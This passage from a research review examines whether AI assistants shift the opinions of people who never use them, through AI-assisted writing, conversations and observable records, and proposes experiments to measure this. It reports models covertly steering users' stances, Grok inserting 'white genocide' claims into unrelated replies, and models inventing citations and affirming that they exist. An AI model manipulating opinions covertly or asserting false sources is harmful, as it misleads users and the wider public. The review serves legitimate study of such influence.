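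Readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved in any of them. The researchers compared ratings of each writer's own paragraph and the AI-assisted one, leaving out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own. On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated the same people 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident when AI had helped them, and rated their writing 23.4 points more informative. The writers also seemed more hopeful, less angry and better educated.

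AI-assisted writers also seemed more alike. Ratings varied less for 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5, mainly because AI made hesitant writers sound sure of themselves. Writers whose own paragraphs put them in the bottom tenth for confidence gained about 18 points, while those in the top tenth gained fewer than 3. Some of that difference in gains could be chance, since a paragraph that happened to get low ratings leaves more room for its AI version to score higher, but this problem doesn't affect the smaller spread.

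All three models changed readers' impressions in much the same direction. The changes occurred even when the model rewrote a full paragraph, but they were about twice as large when it had only a rating or bullet points to work from.

These changes are hard to prevent. In a second experiment, warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not lead them to edit more or to choose their own text more often. In a third, telling the model to preserve the writer's position had no clear effect. Generating several versions and picking the one predicted to stay closest to the writer's position cut the added extremity by more than half. But fewer writers preferred the AI text (49%, down from 59%), and the paragraphs had lost some of the confidence and clarity that writers liked.

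The change was in what these readers believed about other people. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what the writers had said about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. Someone who reads many such posts could come to think that the public is more extreme and more certain than it is, without changing their own mind about any policy. This would still be second-hand influence, but surveys that cover only people's own opinions would not detect it.

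### Do readers trust and believe AI-assisted writers more?

Röttger and colleagues recruited another 8,798 readers for two more experiments. In one, 802 people played a trust game. For each paragraph they read, they received 20p and decided how much of it to give to the author. They were told that the author would get triple whatever they gave and could choose how much to send back, so giving more showed more trust. Readers gave AI-assisted authors an average of 1.56p more than unaided authors.

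In the other study, 7,996 people rated their agreement with a proposal on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than paragraphs written without AI did. This is direct evidence that AI assistance can change the opinions of people who only read the result.

Both effects depended on how much the AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer. For these experiments, the researchers selected the 200 pairs of paragraphs whose ratings differed most and the 200 whose ratings differed least.

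| | Largest differences | Smallest differences | All selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money given to the author | 2.49p | 0.58p | 1.56p |
| Extra shift in opinion (points) | 2.87 | No significant effect | 1.41 |

The overall figures average two extremes and leave out the pairs in between, so the effect of a typical AI-assisted paragraph could be larger or smaller than 1.41 points.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the effects come from AI that distorts how readers see a writer, rather than from AI assistance as such. But their measure of distortion counts every change in ratings, including gains in clarity and informativeness. The pairs with the largest differences probably include many where a model replaced a vague paragraph with a well-argued one. A good human editor might have made those paragraphs just as persuasive. If so, the effect on readers would still be real, but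 it would come largely from better writing rather than from anything peculiar to models.

The researchers don't report screening readers for their own use of AI, so these readers are not strict non-users. They came from Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and Sehgal and colleagues found that many participants in such studies use ChatGPT every week. The comparison is still valid because each reader saw randomly assigned paragraphs, so readers' own habits can't explain why one kind of paragraph persuaded them more. But strict non-users tend to be older, and they might respond differently.

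### Whose opinion reaches the reader?

The persuasion experiment shows readers moving towards the position in the paragraph, which is usually the writer's own. If people on both sides of an issue use AI, both sides become more persuasive and the effects can cancel out. Suppose a share p of AI-assisted posts supports a policy and the rest oppose it. If every post gains 1.41 points of persuasive power, the average extra push on readers is

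1.41p − 1.41(1 − p) = 1.41(2p − 1).

If equal numbers of AI users write for each side, the average push is zero. If 70% write in favour, the average push is 0.56 points towards that side. AI assistance that only strengthens people's arguments therefore amplifies its users' opinions rather than spreading the model's.

A model's own opinion can reach readers only if it changes which side people argue. Jakesch and colleagues measured this by scoring the sentences in people's posts from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (good), and found that the assistant moved the average sentence by 0.29 towards its side. As an invented example, if a wholly favourable post moved readers by 4 points and a half-favourable one by 2, these posts would move readers by an average of 0.29 × 4, or about 1.2 points, towards the model's position.

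That estimate is for an assistant deliberately set up to take sides. Ordinary models take sides less openly, although Tsirtsis and colleagues found that most of the models' edits to contested posts shifted opinions in a consistent direction. The estimate also combines two experiments on different topics, in different countries, with models released years apart, and no single group of readers has shown this effect.

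### Conversation partners

Because a conversation partner replies, any influence may show in what they say as well as in what they think. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) had 1,574 people chat online about gun control in October 2022, each paired with someone who disagreed. In some pairs, one person had an AI assistant that regularly offered three ways to rephrase a message before sending it. One restated the other person's view, one acknowledged their right to hold it, and one was more polite. Users accepted a rephrasing two thirds of the time.

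The researchers surveyed both people in each conversation. When a user had received at least one set of suggestions, their partner rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher on measures such as feeling understood and respected. The partner was also more willing to respect gun-debate opponents in general, by about 2.5 points, or about 6 in full-length conversations. Users' respect for opponents rose by a similar amount, but their ratings of the conversation rose less, perhaps because the messages they received were not rephrased.

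After talking to somebody who had an assistant, people without one showed greater respect for opponents in general, including those outside the conversation. However, the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later and found no sign that the effects had lasted.

Neither person's views on gun policy changed more than in conversations without an assistant. This is little evidence about whether a model's opinions can pass through a user, because Argyle and colleagues designed the assistant to leave each message's position unchanged.

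*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) studied the short replies that messaging apps suggest, such as "I like it". The researchers had 219 pairs of online workers discuss how their platform should handle unfairly rejected work. They randomized separately whether each person had suggested replies, and neither partner could see whether the other had them.

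The researchers estimated how one person's use of suggested replies affected the other person in the conversation. They compared people whose partners had the feature with people whose partners did not, then divided the difference by how much having the feature increased the use of suggested replies. Comparing heavy and light users would have been misleading, because people choose how many suggestions to send and friendly people might choose more.

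The more suggested replies a person sent, the more cooperative their partner found them and the closer the partner felt to them. Partners also wrote more positive messages, even counting only the messages they typed themselves. The change in tone was small. A rise of ten percentage points in one person's use of suggested replies made the other's typed messages about 0.02 more positive on a scale from −1 to 1.

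A second experiment with 291 pairs casts some doubt on this last result. Both people in each pair received the same kind of suggestions (positive, negative or standard) or none. Negative suggestions led to more negative conversations than positive or standard ones did. But the differences between the groups nearly vanished when the researchers looked only at messages people had typed themselves. If the tone of suggested replies spread readily to a partner's own words, those differences should have remained.

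Suspicion of AI use had the opposite effect from actual use. People who thought their partner used suggested replies rated that partner as less cooperative, whether or not they were right. Their guesses correlated only weakly with the truth (0.22). The causation may run the other way, since a curt or distant partner might seem more like a machine. But if suspicion does reduce warmth, a user's influence on other people may depend on those people not noticing the AI. Hohenstein and colleagues measured tone and people's impressions of each other, but not whether anybody changed their mind about the topic.

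Song and colleagues studied a situation closer to that of a user who talks to a chatbot and later discusses the same topic unaided. The topic was whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Participants changed their position in 59% of cases when the chatbot always disagreed with them, 33% when it always agreed and 31% when it gave both sides. When they then talked with a person, participants expressed agreement in 49% of exchanges if their chatbot had always agreed with them and 31% if it had always disagreed.

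That difference in agreement is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treated 502 exchanges as independent although they came from only 83 people. After the balanced chatbot, the figure was 39%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two figures.

The human partner in these conversations was a research assistant who followed a script, disagreeing at first and then moving towards consensus. This kept the conversations comparable, but it meant the partner had no real opinion to change. The study measured opinion and tone only in the people who had used the chatbot.

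Two experiments on group discussion have a different limitation. Everyone in a group received the same treatment, so the researchers could not measure how non-users respond to AI users. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of three had better discussions when all the members had first examined their own views with a chatbot. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) assigned whole sessions of 6 to 15 people to one kind of AI assistance or to none.

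### Has any study followed one opinion from model to user to non-user?

| Study | User's opinion | Other person's opinion | Other person's tone, trust or attitude to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Shifted | Not measured | Not measured |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Shifted | Not measured | Not measured |
| Röttger and colleagues | Not tested | Shifted towards the text | More trust in the writer |
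| Argyle and colleagues | No added shift | No added shift | Felt more understood, more respect for opponents |
| Hohenstein and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Warmer ratings, slightly more positive messages |
| Song and colleagues | Shifted | Not measured | Not measured |

Studies have found that models can change what users think and write, and that AI-assisted text can change what readers think. But none of these studies tested whether an opinion passes from a model to a user and then to somebody else. Brinkmann and colleagues followed a machine's puzzle-solving strategy through several rounds of human learners, but those learners could see that the strategy earned more points.

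The evidence is stronger for influence through writing than through conversation. A post can pass a model's argument on to readers even if its author doesn't believe it, and every reader sees the same text. The main remaining uncertainties are how large the effect is and how often ordinary assistants push people towards one side.

Influence through conversation requires more steps. The user has to adopt the opinion, still hold it when the subject comes up, and argue for it well enough to persuade somebody. In the experiment on basic income, a chatbot instructed to raise the subject found a natural opening in only about 3.4% of conversations. People who have changed their minds a little have no such instructions and may mention basic income to a friend even less often.

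People who like to argue about politics are an exception, since they bring up the subject themselves. But Velez and colleagues point out that the people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change. So the users with the most chances to pass on a model's opinion may be the least likely to adopt it. Researchers could test this with an experiment that changes one person's view, followed by a survey of the people they talk to.

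## Which experiments could measure belief change passed on second-hand?

In an ordinary randomised trial, researchers compare people they treated with people they didn't. The comparison is valid only if treating one person doesn't affect anyone else, and second-hand influence breaks that condition by definition.

Suppose a conversation with a chatbot shifts its users' beliefs by 0.36 standard deviations, as the open argument about basic income did, and their friends' beliefs then shift by 0.3 times as much, or 0.108. The 0.3 is the pass-through, the second-hand effect as a share of the first-hand one. If those friends are the control group, the trial will report an effect of 0.36 − 0.108 = 0.252. That figure, Y(1, high) − Y(0, high) in the notation of the first section, understates the effect on users and does not show that the friends' beliefs changed.

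Recruiting strangers protects the estimate of the first-hand effect, because participants are unlikely to influence each other, but it misses the second-hand effect. Velez and colleagues invited almost five million registered voters to find their 3,160 participants, so few of them are likely to have known each other. Any friends and relatives they influenced were outside the study. To measure that influence, researchers have to randomise whether a non-user's contacts receive the treatment, and then survey the non-user.

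### Conversations in a laboratory

Political scientists faced the same problem with partisan television, which few people watch but many hear about. Druckman, Levendusky and McLain (2018), in *No Need to Watch*, randomly assigned some participants to watch partisan news clips and then had them talk in small groups with people who had not watched. The opinions of people who only joined the discussion shifted about as much as those of people who had seen the clips when everyone in the group supported the same party. The effect was weaker in groups that mixed the parties.

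A pass-through near one is much higher than most people would guess. The setting helps explain it, because people discussed the same topic straight after the clips and had little reason to object. Like-minded people can also become more extreme just by talking to each other, so such a study needs comparison groups that hold the same discussion without anyone having seen the source.

An AI version could pair a person who talks to a chatbot with a non-user, confirmed from account records, who waits in another room during the chat. The chatbot would argue for basic income in half of the pairs and chat about autumn, the neutral topic Velez and colleagues used, in the other half. All the pairs would then discuss basic income for ten minutes. Researchers would keep phones out of the room and record the discussion to make sure that nobody read out or displayed the chatbot's text. They would measure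 the change in the non-user's private answers about basic income.

Song and colleagues came close to this design, but they used a scripted research assistant in place of a real participant and required the discussion to continue until both people agreed. Under that rule, a partner might say they agreed just to finish.

In Argyle and colleagues' experiment, pairs of people discussed gun control while an AI assistant rephrased messages. This design would also directly test whether belief change is passed on second-hand if the assistant favoured one side.

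A laboratory study measures what a conversation does once it happens. It can't show how often a user would raise the subject at home.

### Housemates and friends

In *Is Voting Contagious?*, Nickerson (2008) let people talk, or not, as they normally would. Canvassers visited households with two registered voters. Whoever opened the door heard either an appeal to vote or, as a placebo, an appeal to recycle. Nickerson then compared the other voter's turnout between the two groups.

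Many people don't answer the door, and those who do may live in households that vote more anyway. Because the comparison group gets a placebo visit with a recycling appeal, researchers can compare only the households in each group where somebody answered.

In both of Nickerson's experiments, the appeal raised housemates' turnout by about 60% as much as it raised turnout among those who heard it. According to Dahlgaard et al., in *How voter mobilization from short text messages travels*, later experiments found that the effects of mailings spread similarly within households and that effects also spread between friends, but found no evidence of spread from one household to another.

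Opinions probably pass on less easily than voting. Someone who has spoken to a canvasser can relay the whole appeal to a housemate in one sentence ("there's an election today, are you coming?"), and the two can walk to the polling station together. Most people already think they ought to vote, whereas someone passing on an argument for basic income has to persuade a housemate who may disagree. The housemate may also have overheard the canvasser, which would make part of the 60% first-hand.

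In an AI version, researchers would recruit pairs who live together, one a chatbot user and the other a non-user. The user would have one long conversation at home about either basic income or autumn. A week later, the non-user would answer a survey on a dozen topics, including basic income. The analysis would include only pairs in which the user finished the conversation, and the researchers would check that the topic didn't affect how many finished. The non-user is more likely to see the conversation directly than in a laboratory study, because people who live together share tablets and read over each other's shoulders. The researchers could send the user a private link that expires after one session, and ask the non-user at the end whether they had seen any of the conversation.

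### Treating different shares of a group

Three friends who repeat one chatbot's answer may persuade a non-user more than one friend does. *Toward Causal Inference with Interference* (Hudgens and Halloran, 2008) sets out the theory of trials that can measure this. Researchers first randomly assign what share of each group to treat, then randomly choose which members to treat. They estimate the spillover effect by comparing untreated people in heavily treated groups with untreated people in groups where nobody was treated.

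For example, *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) re-examines a cash transfer programme in Malawi, using data on 665 schoolgirls in 42 areas. Researchers had offered cash to none, a third, two thirds or all of the girls in each area. They can look for spillover among the girls who received no offer, so areas where every girl received one don't help measure it.

For AI, the groups could be workplaces, student residences or clubs. Before randomisation, the researchers would list each group's non-users and exclude them from treatment. They would then give none, a third or two thirds of the remaining members an assistant that leans slightly towards one side of a low-stakes local question, such as whether the town should pedestrianise a street. The other members would get the same assistant without the lean. After two months, the researchers would measure the non-users'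 opinions on that question. Because the list was drawn up in advance, the non-users in different groups should be alike on average, even though they differ from the users around them.

This design requires that influence stays within groups. If people in a no-lean workplace have friends in one where most colleagues have the slanted assistant, the comparison group's beliefs may shift too, making the estimate too small. Researchers could choose groups in different towns, or map friendships and count each non-user's treated friends. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) extends Hudgens and Halloran's methods to such networks, using an experiment on how changes in participants' attitudes and behaviour might affect their peers. Researchers could check logs to see whether a listed non-user had opened the assistant, and should ask about other chatbots in the survey.

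### How many non-users would a study need?

For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/d² = 15.68/d²,

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists.

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a small pass-through requires a much larger sample. With a pass-through of 0.3, the first-hand effect of 0.36 becomes 0.108, which requires about 1,350 non-users per group. The effect of 0.034 from eight weeks of covert argument becomes 0.0102, which requires about 151,000 per group.

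| Assumed pass-through | After one open conversation (0.36) | After eight weeks of covert argument (0.034) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,100 per group | 1,360,000 per group |
| 0.3 | 1,350 per group | 151,000 per group |
| 0.6 | 340 per group | 37,700 per group |

The figure of 0.3 is a guess. It is half of what Nickerson found for voting and close to the rough estimate for words from the guessing game. The table also assumes that every non-user has the relevant conversation. If only half of them do, the average effect halves and the study needs four times as many people.

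Surveying several non-users from one group raises the required sample size further, because colleagues tend to have similar opinions and each extra one adds less information. The multiplier is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of non-users per group and ρ is the correlation between their opinions. With 20 non-users in each workplace and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the required sample rises from 1,350 non-users to about 2,630, or some 130 workplaces, for each share treated. Pairs avoid this increase because each contributes a single non-user.

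Asking for people's opinions before the treatment reduces the required sample. If opinions before and after have a correlation of r, adjusting for the earlier answer multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, a sample of 1,350 falls to about 490. In the basic income experiment, which had 2,566 respondents, a simple comparison of group averages would have had a standard error of nearly 0.04. Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of each person's opinion, among other things, and reported a standard error of 0.018. Without the adjustment, they would have needed roughly four or five times as many people for the same precision.

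Pushing the two groups in opposite directions also helps. If the chatbot argues for basic income in one group and equally strongly against it in the other, the gap between the two sets of non-users doubles to 0.216. About 340 per group would then be enough even without earlier measures.

In trials with many connected groups, researchers can also choose more carefully whom to treat. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) applies an optimised assignment to a cash transfer trial that had treated between a third and two thirds of each group of villages. The optimised assignment improved the precision of the spillover estimate as much as adding 100% to 250% more participants would have, but made the estimate of the direct effect somewhat less precise.

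An ordinary research budget could therefore pay for a study that detects a second-hand effect of the open conversation, but not one that detects the covert effect. Even with a correlation of 0.9 between earlier and later opinions, the covert study would need about 29,000 non-users per group, down from 151,000.

### A chatbot trial in a hospital

At least one AI study has already randomised in two stages. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 117 of the 179 outpatient doctors at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, to an exposed group. Half of the online appointments with these doctors came with access to a medical chatbot before the visit. Patients of the other 62 doctors never received access.

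The chatbot attached cautions to about 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines and about 90% of its mentions of antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine. It recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients with access to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test.

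These changes are arguably second-hand already. The doctor had not talked to this chatbot, but prescribed less after seeing a patient who had access to it. The effect was concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' input. However, a doctor who leaves out an antibiotic because the patient objects may not have changed their mind about antibiotics.

The second stage of randomisation helps to separate compliance from a change of mind. If doctors had come to share the chatbot's caution, they should also have prescribed less to patients without access. Chen and colleagues found no difference in prescribing to those patients between exposed and unexposed doctors. Any differences between the two groups of doctors also disappeared as soon as the experiment ended.

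This null result can't rule out a modest spillover. The experiment lasted a month, and only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, so exposed doctors met a chatbot user in about one in twelve of the visits studied. If 30% of the direct effect had carried over to other patients, prescriptions would have fallen by 1.4 points. By the formula above, detecting that drop would take about 9,300 visits per group, but the researchers had about 5,900. Grouping visits by doctor increases the number needed, though using records of each doctor's earlier prescribing could reduce it. The researchers also measured only decisions and did not test whether doctors' beliefs about medicines had changed.

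*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) measured beliefs in small online networks with 1,265 participants. People rated whether a political statement was true, saw three responses and could change their rating. In the control sessions, all three responses came from other participants. In the treatment sessions, one came from a chatbot that gave accurate information tailored to the reader. Ratings moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on a five-point scale in the treatment sessions and by 0.10 in the control sessions.

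Every participant in a treatment session saw a chatbot's response, so the difference between treatment and control sessions can't show what anyone picked up second-hand. The people they went on to follow had more accurate beliefs than the people followed in control sessions, so a model could influence people partly by changing whom they listen to. But the people they followed had chatbots too, which may have made accurate people easier to find. If Proma and colleagues had given a chatbot to only some members of each network, they could have tested whether the other members' beliefs also became more accurate.

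### People who never signed up

Nickerson could study housemates without asking them anything because public records show who voted in US elections. Opinions aren't recorded this way, so the non-user normally has to answer a survey, and researchers have to decide when to ask for consent.

Recruiting the non-user only after the conversation keeps them from paying special attention to the topic, but by then they have been the target of a persuasion attempt they never agreed to. It also rules out surveying them beforehand. Worse, the treatment could affect who agrees to answer. A couple who argued about basic income all week may be less willing to take a survey on it than a couple who talked about autumn, and the non-users who do answer would no longer be comparable across groups. Recruiting both people at the start is better ethically and statistically, though it makes the conversation a little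 less natural.

Consent from the users does not cover their contacts. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, but did not tell the participants' friends. In a workplace trial, coworkers who never enrolled would also hear the slanted arguments, and if researchers later explained the study to the participants, the explanation would not reach all of those coworkers. Researchers can limit the harm by using accurate arguments on a low-stakes topic and by afterwards giving both sides to everyone they can contact. They should not collect the private messages of people who have not agreed to take part.

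Full disclosure to participants beforehand would change the result. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive purpose reduced persuasion by about a quarter of a standard deviation. People who were told also argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. Telling people only that they were talking to an AI had no such effect. Researchers could therefore use the consent form to tell participants that they will talk to a chatbot and may encounter persuasive arguments, without naming the topic.

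Some participants will guess the purpose anyway. In the basic income experiment, the covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations), even though its arguments were brief. A user who notices may warn a friend, whose opinion might then shift away from the chatbot's position. Researchers should ask both people what they thought the study was about, but only after the opinion questions. They should also keep those who guessed correctly in the main analysis. The slanted chatbot makes a correct guess more likely, so removing these people would mean the two groups were no longer comparable.

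### How long would the change last?

A second-hand effect can fade twice, first in the user before they talk to a friend, and then in the friend. In Velez and colleagues' test on social media, 60% of the users' shift remained after three weeks. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, and a user raised the subject only after three weeks, the first-hand effect would have fallen from 0.36 to about 0.22. If 30% of that passed to the friend, the friend would move by 0.065, and the study would need about 3,700 non-users per group, compared with 1,350 if nothing faded.

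Walter (2025) found in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* that the effects of persuasion by a chatbot persisted after one month. Those participants talked to the chatbot themselves, and hearing a friend's summary may have a weaker effect.

Researchers should therefore survey non-users at least twice, soon after the conversation and again about a month later. People who have just spent ten minutes with a pleasant stranger may report agreement out of politeness, and they would have less reason to in a private survey a month later. Measuring the later effect requires recruiting more people, because the effect will probably have shrunk and some participants will have dropped out. In the basic income experiment, 81% answered the final survey about eight weeks after randomisation. At that rate, a study that needs 1,350 answers per group has to recruit about 1,670 people per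 group.

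## Which records could reveal second-hand drift in beliefs or values outside experiments?

A trial can follow a few thousand people for a month or two. If models change non-users' opinions over years, researchers will have to look for the effect in opinion polls and other records, and rule out other causes without random assignment.

### Stance profiles

Researchers can study vocabulary because they can find out in advance which words models favour. The equivalent for opinions is a stance profile, which shows how a model's answers differ from the public's. If models are changing non-users' opinions, those opinions should shift most on the questions where the model and the public differ most, and only after the model's release.

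Suppose a long-running survey asks people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100. To test for second-hand drift, a researcher would put the same questions to a model and, for each one, subtract the public's average answer before the model's release from the model's answer. The researcher would then calculate how far non-users' average answer moved in the two years after the release and subtract how far it moved in the two years before.

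| Proposal | Public before release | Model | Score | Change in the two years before | Change in the two years after | Extra change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-day working week | 50 | 80 | +30 | +2 | +5 | +3 |
| Tolls on city roads | 45 | 55 | +10 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Compulsory school uniforms | 60 | 40 | −20 | +1 | −1 | −2 |

The extra change is a tenth of the score on every question, so these non-users have moved a tenth of the way towards the model, beyond what the earlier trends would predict. Real answers would be messier, and the researcher would fit the line

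extra change = a + b × score,

where b measures the pull towards the model and a is any shift common to all the questions. In a placebo test with earlier release dates, b should be close to zero. Three questions are far too few, since the extra changes would fall in the same order as the scores one time in six by chance.

The poll used for the score should not also be the starting point for the trend. Suppose the last poll before the release is, by chance, 2 points too low on one question. The score is then 2 points too high. The change before the release is 2 points too small and the change after it 2 points too large, so the extra change is 4 points too high. Errors like this make b positive even if nobody's opinion has moved. Taking the score from a separate survey avoids the problem.

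Measuring the model's opinion is also difficult because its answers depend on how it is asked. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) examines how arguments in a prompt shift models' political answers, and cites earlier work showing that answers also depend on whether the model must pick an option or can reply freely. The researcher must also ask for the model's own answer, not its prediction of how the public would answer. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) studies how well models reproduce the spread of Americans' poll answers. A model could predict every poll correctly and still argue for one side when a user asks for advice.

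A better score might come from how models change people's writing. When Tsirtsis and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna improve posts about gun control, it turned 20.8% of the posts opposing gun control into posts supporting it, and only 0.6% of supporting posts into opposing ones. On the death penalty, it turned 11.2% of supporting posts into opposing ones and 1.6% of opposing posts into supporting ones. Software classified the stance of each post, so some of these reversals may be classification errors.

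The score could also be based on how far conversations with models shift users' opinions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured this on 65 policy questions, using 4,088 conversations with six models. Researchers could test whether non-users' opinions have since shifted most on the questions where users' opinions shifted most. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that links models to a shift in overall public opinion.

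Shared causes are harder to rule out for opinions than for words. No event in 2023 gave people an obvious reason to say "delve", but people change their minds about policies for many reasons, and developers train models on the same books and newspapers that persuade people. Questions where experts already disagreed with the public will often get high scores, and the public may come to agree with the experts without chatbots' influence. *DeliberationBench* found that conversations with models shifted opinions in much the same way as deliberative polls, in which a cross-section of the public reads briefing material, debates it and questions experts. If the wider public's opinions shift the same way, people may have heard the same arguments elsewhere.

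Other opinions were already gaining ground. GPT-5.6 Luna turned 14.8% of posts against legalising marijuana into posts in favour, and 1.2% the other way. Support for legalisation in the United States had been growing for decades before ChatGPT, so further growth is weak evidence of influence. Subtracting the earlier trend doesn't help if that growth was about to speed up or level off. The most useful questions are therefore ones where models disagree with experts or favour the side that was already losing support, though there may not be many of these.

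### Survey panels

In a survey panel, researchers question the same people repeatedly, instead of different people each time as in many polls. They can therefore see whose opinions changed and what had changed around those people beforehand.

Panels that cover whole households are particularly useful. The UK's Understanding Society, for example, interviews the adults in the same homes every year. If a panel like this recorded each person's use of models, researchers could identify non-users and the year someone they live with started using one. They could then compare the beliefs and values of non-users whose partners started early with those of non-users whose partners had not yet started.

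Suppose that average support for a policy rises from 50 to 54 among non-users whose partners took up ChatGPT in 2024. Over the same period, it rises from 48 to 50 among non-users whose partners will not take it up until 2026. The estimated second-hand effect is

(54 − 50) − (50 − 48) = 2 points.

The two groups' opinions should have moved in parallel before 2024, and researchers can check whether they did. The comparison group should also exclude people whose partners started using AI years earlier, because those people's opinions may still be shifting.

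The main weakness is that people don't start using chatbots at random. Someone may start because of a new job or a university course, and bring home opinions from new colleagues as well as from ChatGPT. Workplaces are less prone to this problem because the employer usually chooses when to buy a chatbot for its staff, but a company that does so may be changing many other things too. Stance profiles could help because, although a partner's new job might change a non-user's opinions, there is no particular reason to expect the largest changes on the questions where ChatGPT differs from the public.

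Non-users also leave the group when they start using a model. Suppose ten non-users have an average score of 50 on some question, and the two who start using a chatbot each scored 70. The remaining eight average 45, so non-users appear to have moved by 5 points although nobody changed their mind. Tracking each person's answers over time avoids this error. But people who still refuse to use a chatbot after several years may also be the hardest to influence, so the estimate would apply only to them.

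The survey in *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) recorded both people's use of models and their trust in them. Between 63% and 70% of respondents at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of model-generated information on topics such as elections, climate change and health. If a panel of whole households answered such questions every year, researchers could test whether non-users' beliefs or values change more when the user they live with trusts the chatbot. To correct for under-reported AI use, the panel would also need account records from members who agree to share them.

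Also, no household panel has enough non-users to detect an effect as small as the one assumed earlier for eight weeks of covert argument. Years of ordinary exposure could add up to a larger effect, but nobody knows whether they do.

### Blocks, outages and model changes

Sometimes an AI service changes on a known date for reasons unrelated to public opinion. Researchers can then compare people affected by the change with people who weren't, or compare opinions just before and just after it.

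In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose.

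The block could show how quickly people's writing changes when they lose a model, but it is unlikely to show a change in non-users' beliefs. It directly affected only ChatGPT's users in Italy, and everyone else could still read what models had already written. If second-hand influence moved opinions by one point a year, four weeks without it would make a difference of less than 0.1 points. Longer restrictions would give beliefs more time to diverge, but people get around those too. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2025) found in *Where there's a will there's a way* that scientists use ChatGPT more in countries where it is off limits.

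Outages could help researchers tell a model's text apart from habits its users have absorbed. People who normally ask ChatGPT to draft their posts must write them unaided during an outage, unless they switch to another model. If those posts still contain more words and arguments typical of ChatGPT than the same people's posts from before 2022, the users have probably picked them up. Outages usually last only hours, so they can't reveal a slow change in anybody's beliefs.

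A change of default model can help researchers separate a model's influence from some of the causes that affect both models and public opinion. In August 2025, for instance, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. Researchers could score each survey question by how far, and in which direction, GPT-5's answer differs from its predecessor's, then test whether opinions began to move the same way. Expert opinion and existing trends would produce the same pattern only if they happened to shift on the same questions at the same time. The change reached ChatGPT's users almost at once, and could reach non-users only through them. However, successive models from one company may give similar answers to most political questions, leaving little change to detect.

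On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions. Anyone reading those conversations could see the replies, including people who had never asked Grok anything. Using X's records, researchers could survey people who read a conversation shortly before Grok replied and compare them with people who read it shortly after. To find second-hand influence, they would then have to study those readers' friends.

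Polls of the general public would be much less useful, because the subject was already in the news. The United States had admitted a first group of white South Africans as refugees two days earlier, and a week later President Trump confronted South Africa's president with similar claims. News coverage also presented Grok's replies as a malfunction, which may have made people less likely to believe them.

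### Tracers

A tracer is a distinctive claim, phrase or error whose only plausible source is a model. It might show where a particular person got an opinion, which a shift in the polls doesn't. Researchers would look for an error in a model's output, check that nobody had made it before the model did, and then search for it in the writing of people who used no model.

References to papers that don't exist are the most common candidates for such records. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Misprints and obscure sources also produce references that match nothing in a database, so the study used the rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. It estimated that models had invented 146,932 references in four collections of papers in 2025. Of the invented references in biology preprints,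 85.3% remained in the published versions.

Most of these cases are probably direct use, in which an author asks a model for sources and doesn't check them. Influence becomes second-hand when another author copies the reference from the finished paper. Zhao and colleagues' main count misses invented references that have been copied widely, because it treats a reference as valid if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite the same title. In a separate check, they found a growing number of references that match no real publication but that Google Scholar already lists because other papers cite them.

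Ben Williamson, who edits an academic journal, received a submission in late 2025 that contained one such reference, to a nonexistent 2021 paper by Williamson called "Education governance and datafication". In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes finding the same title online with a co-author, a different journal and the year 2022.

Tay reports in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar listed 43 citations of an invented paper. The site creates entries for some references that it can't match to a document, so an invented paper can look real to the next person who searches for it. The free version of ChatGPT also told Tay that the paper existed, and gave as its source a web page that only cited it.

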